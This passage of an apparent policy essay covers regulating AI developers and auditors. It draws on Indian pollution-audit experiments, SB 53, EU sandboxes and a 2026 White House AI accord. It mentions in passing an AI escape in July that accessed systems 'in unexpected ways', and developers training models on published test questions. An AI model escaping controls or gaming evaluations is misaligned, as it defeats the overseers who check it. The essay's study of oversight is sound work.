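If failures harm only a firm's own customers, the regulator does best to make the four large firms even safer, because they serve nearly everyone. If a failure harms everybody, the regulator does much better to bring the small, careless firm up to the others' level. Customers can also leave a firm when they learn of its bad record, but leaving doesn't protect them from a failure that harms everybody, such as one that causes a pandemic.

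A regulator can tolerate wide differences in matters like cookie banners, and learn from them, because a confusing banner mostly affects the site's visitors and its owner can correct it. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, people who have never heard of its developer can die, and the developer's size doesn't limit the damage. This risk calls for a minimum standard that covers every developer able to cause it. It is also a reason not to exempt companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties. Exempting models trained with little computing power is easier to defend, since weaker models can usually do less harm.

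A clear minimum standard may discourage firms from exceeding it. When clearer guidance brought all five invented firms to 0.6, the least strict firm rose from 0.4, but the average fell from 0.72. That change is worthwhile only if the least strict firm determines the overall danger.

Strict rules can do harm, so a regulator that sets a minimum standard for blocking illegal posts also has to limit wrongful blocking, as China's standard does for chatbots.

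### When a precise rule is worth writing

Guidance and numerical thresholds help most when firms disagree about what a law means. Kaplow argues that the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often the law will apply. Suppose a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard and saves $50,000 of legal work each time somebody applies it. The savings cover the extra cost after 40 uses. A rule about reject buttons would apply to 40 websites almost at once. Ten AI developers that each release four models a year would take a full year to apply a rule about a particular safety test 40 times, so that rule would lose money if the test went out of date after six months.

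Kaplow's other argument for rules is that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. But a rule may cover harmless conduct or miss harmful conduct. For example, SB 53's list of reportable incidents did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate choice from whether officials settle its content in advance, so legislators could fix such gaps by writing a more detailed rule. Every firm would then have to read and apply the extra detail, though.

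Firms can also game a fixed measure, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests. Developers can train a model on the exact questions a regulator will ask it if the regulator publishes them, but keeping everything secret loses much of the clarity that made a rule attractive. A reasonable compromise is to publish the subject and the pass mark but keep changing the questions. Legislators could also let a regulator set the numbers and require it to review them every year, which would make the rule easier to update than a statute.

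### Remedies for the other causes

Clearer wording does little for a firm that understands the law but doesn't expect anyone to enforce it; that firm needs to see enforcement. The study of American paper mills suggests that a regulator should spend its money on cases that end in penalties, since one more fine reduced violations much more than one more inspection did. More frequent penalties are also the closest a regulator can come to remedying differences in risk appetite, because it can't make managers cautious, and larger fines work best on firms that are already cautious.

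A regulator can provide shared tools and testing services to firms that lack ability. For example, a public laboratory could lend small AI developers the specialists they need to test whether a model helps with weapons. The laboratory would do little for governance, where the typical developer was furthest behind its best competitors, because steps such as appointing a risk officer don't require one. Free tools also won't change the behavior of a firm that profits from the fault.

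Where market pressure causes the differences, a regulator needs a rule that binds all the main competitors at once. It could also forbid a developer to drop a safeguard because a competitor has released a similar model without it. Several of the twelve safety plans made such a change possible by judging risks relative to competitors.

The objection to the ban is that once anyone can use a dangerous model, the next developer's safeguards prevent little extra harm but may still drive its customers to the careless company. This objection is weak if the same regulator oversees both companies, since it can act against the careless one directly, but stronger if the competitor is abroad or has published a model for anyone to download. The regulator could then allow an exception, but only after the developer had shown that the competing model was as dangerous.

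### Who should pay the auditor?

All these remedies depend on knowing what firms do, and regulators often learn this from auditors the firms hire. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat, India, have had to submit a yearly report by a certified auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements.

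The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
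- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely. The improvement probably didn't come from using better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution under the new one. However, one version of that comparison was statistically weak.

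About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, so the gap between clean and dirty plants narrowed. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. In more than 70 percent of the cases where it acted on readings over ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered the utility to cut off its power. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, the share was less than 10 percent. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little by reporting honestly.

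The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. Two years is also too short to show whether the engineers who repeated the readings would eventually collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

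### Should inspectors choose whom to visit?

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate experiment with an Indian environmental regulator. The researchers doubled the rate of inspections at a group of plants and chose at random where the extra inspections went. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers think the extra visits did little because they went to the wrong plants. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones officials chose themselves. When officials decided where to go, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate that inspections officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would, but this figure comes from a simulation based on the experiment, not from a direct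 comparison.

Officials' judgement was useful even though they knew little about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. But discretion makes the effects of inspections harder to study. Inspecting China's chatbot developers in random order would be the best way to learn whether inspections change their behaviour, but probably a poor way to catch the worst developers. A regulator that wants to do both could make a small share of its visits random, which would also help it find problems its officials don't suspect.

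### From chemical plants to AI developers

The Gujarat audits worked because two people could measure the same water and compare numbers. Some facts in an AI audit can be checked in a similar way, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or locked its test environment. A second team could check these without warning, and the regulator could pay auditors for accuracy. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor would reward caution or guesswork.

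Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to assign them at random. The world has perhaps a dozen leading AI developers and few people who can audit them, so a random draw might give a company an auditor who used to work there. Learning how a developer trains its models also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to spend a lot to understand a client, which seems to fit AI.

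Honest audit reports also need consequences, because a careless developer would have little reason to change if the state did nothing in response. The dirtiest plants cleaned up under a regulator that could close them, whereas SB 53 caps its fines at amounts that are tiny for a large developer.

A regulator with 12 developers can visit them all, so it gains less than the regulator in the inspection study from choosing well whom to visit. It lacks information, because nobody in California has the job of routinely checking whether developers follow their plans. The most transferable finding from Gujarat is that the same audit firms reported differently depending on who paid them and who checked their work, since those incentives are not specific to pollution.

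### California's unfinished choices

The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify" because government bodies can check what companies disclose. The report identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, and these choices affect different causes of divergence among firms.

Specifying how detailed a safety plan must be would mostly affect how firms interpret the rules. If California required every plan to state its risk thresholds in the same format, OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over cyber risk and autonomy would have been easier to settle. The state could standardise the format without choosing the thresholds, so companies could still differ where nobody yet knows the right answer.

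The choice of which companies the law covers affects market pressure, because a developer outside the law can undercut those inside it. The way officials sort incident reports affects what developers infer about enforcement. For example, a developer that reports an incident and hears nothing may conclude that nobody reads the reports.

Carnegie also wants California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The supply of experts is small. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it will be to keep auditors separate from the companies they audit, though they don't show that the report is biased.

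### Audits at different depths

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two aren't yet feasible, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

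Audits would mainly strengthen enforcement signals by making breaches easier to detect. They would help with interpretation only if auditors applied common criteria. Otherwise a developer could choose an auditor who shared its reading of an unclear promise. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

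Under Gujarat's old system, auditors misreported even though the regulator could revoke their certificates. Repeating some of an auditor's work and changing who pays the auditor would therefore probably do more than accreditation alone. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors and for independent checks on audit quality, but none of their eight recommended next steps would change who pays. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they may have a commercial interest in more audits, though not obviously in stricter payment rules.

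### Europe's sandboxes

The EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority explains what the law requires. The authority can't fine a company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, although the company remains liable for any damage. Small firms get priority and generally take part for free.

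Sandboxes should therefore help firms that misunderstand the law or can't afford good lawyers. They will do little about firms that would rather not comply, since those firms have no reason to apply. The authority also publishes its final report only if the company agrees, so competitors with the same question may never see the answer. National authorities could also interpret the same law differently.

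Regulatory sandboxes are a poor fit for the most dangerous models. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities run most of the sandboxes, so the sandboxes' main users will probably be companies that build products on other developers' models.

### Six companies and their auditors

The White House Accord is more ambitious about who takes part but vaguer about what they must do. President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that its steps are voluntary, although the text leaves open making them law later. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally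 binding" and that the government announced no way to enforce it.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column of the table shows what the companies still seem free to decide.

| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
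|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety | its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an external auditor | who, on what terms, and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | which controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls | how demanding the minimum is |
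| 31 January 2027 | aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | what it does about bad findings |

The dates are rules and nearly everything else is a standard. The White House indicated that the controls should ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That covers escapes like the one in July, but each company will still have to decide what counts as unexpected.

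Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the Accord does leave these matters open, and the Gujarat auditors show what can go wrong when rules have such gaps.

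The Accord's strongest effect may be on market pressure. All six companies have promised the same steps by the same dates, so none has to pay for an auditor while its main competitors in the group don't. Companies that didn't sign, including developers abroad, can still undercut them. The Accord should have little effect on enforcement signals, because the auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board. A regulator or court could still use a broken public promise as evidence that a company misled people. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's earlier assurances this way.

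The six companies will probably look the same on whether they have hired an auditor by 31 December. The informative differences will be in what each auditor may see, whether it can publish what it finds, and how much the company pays. The fee could matter most if auditors start competing on price. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor warns that without rules for the profession, auditors who do the work properly risk losing business to those who don't. Gujarat's plants were paying little more than half of what a proper audit cost.
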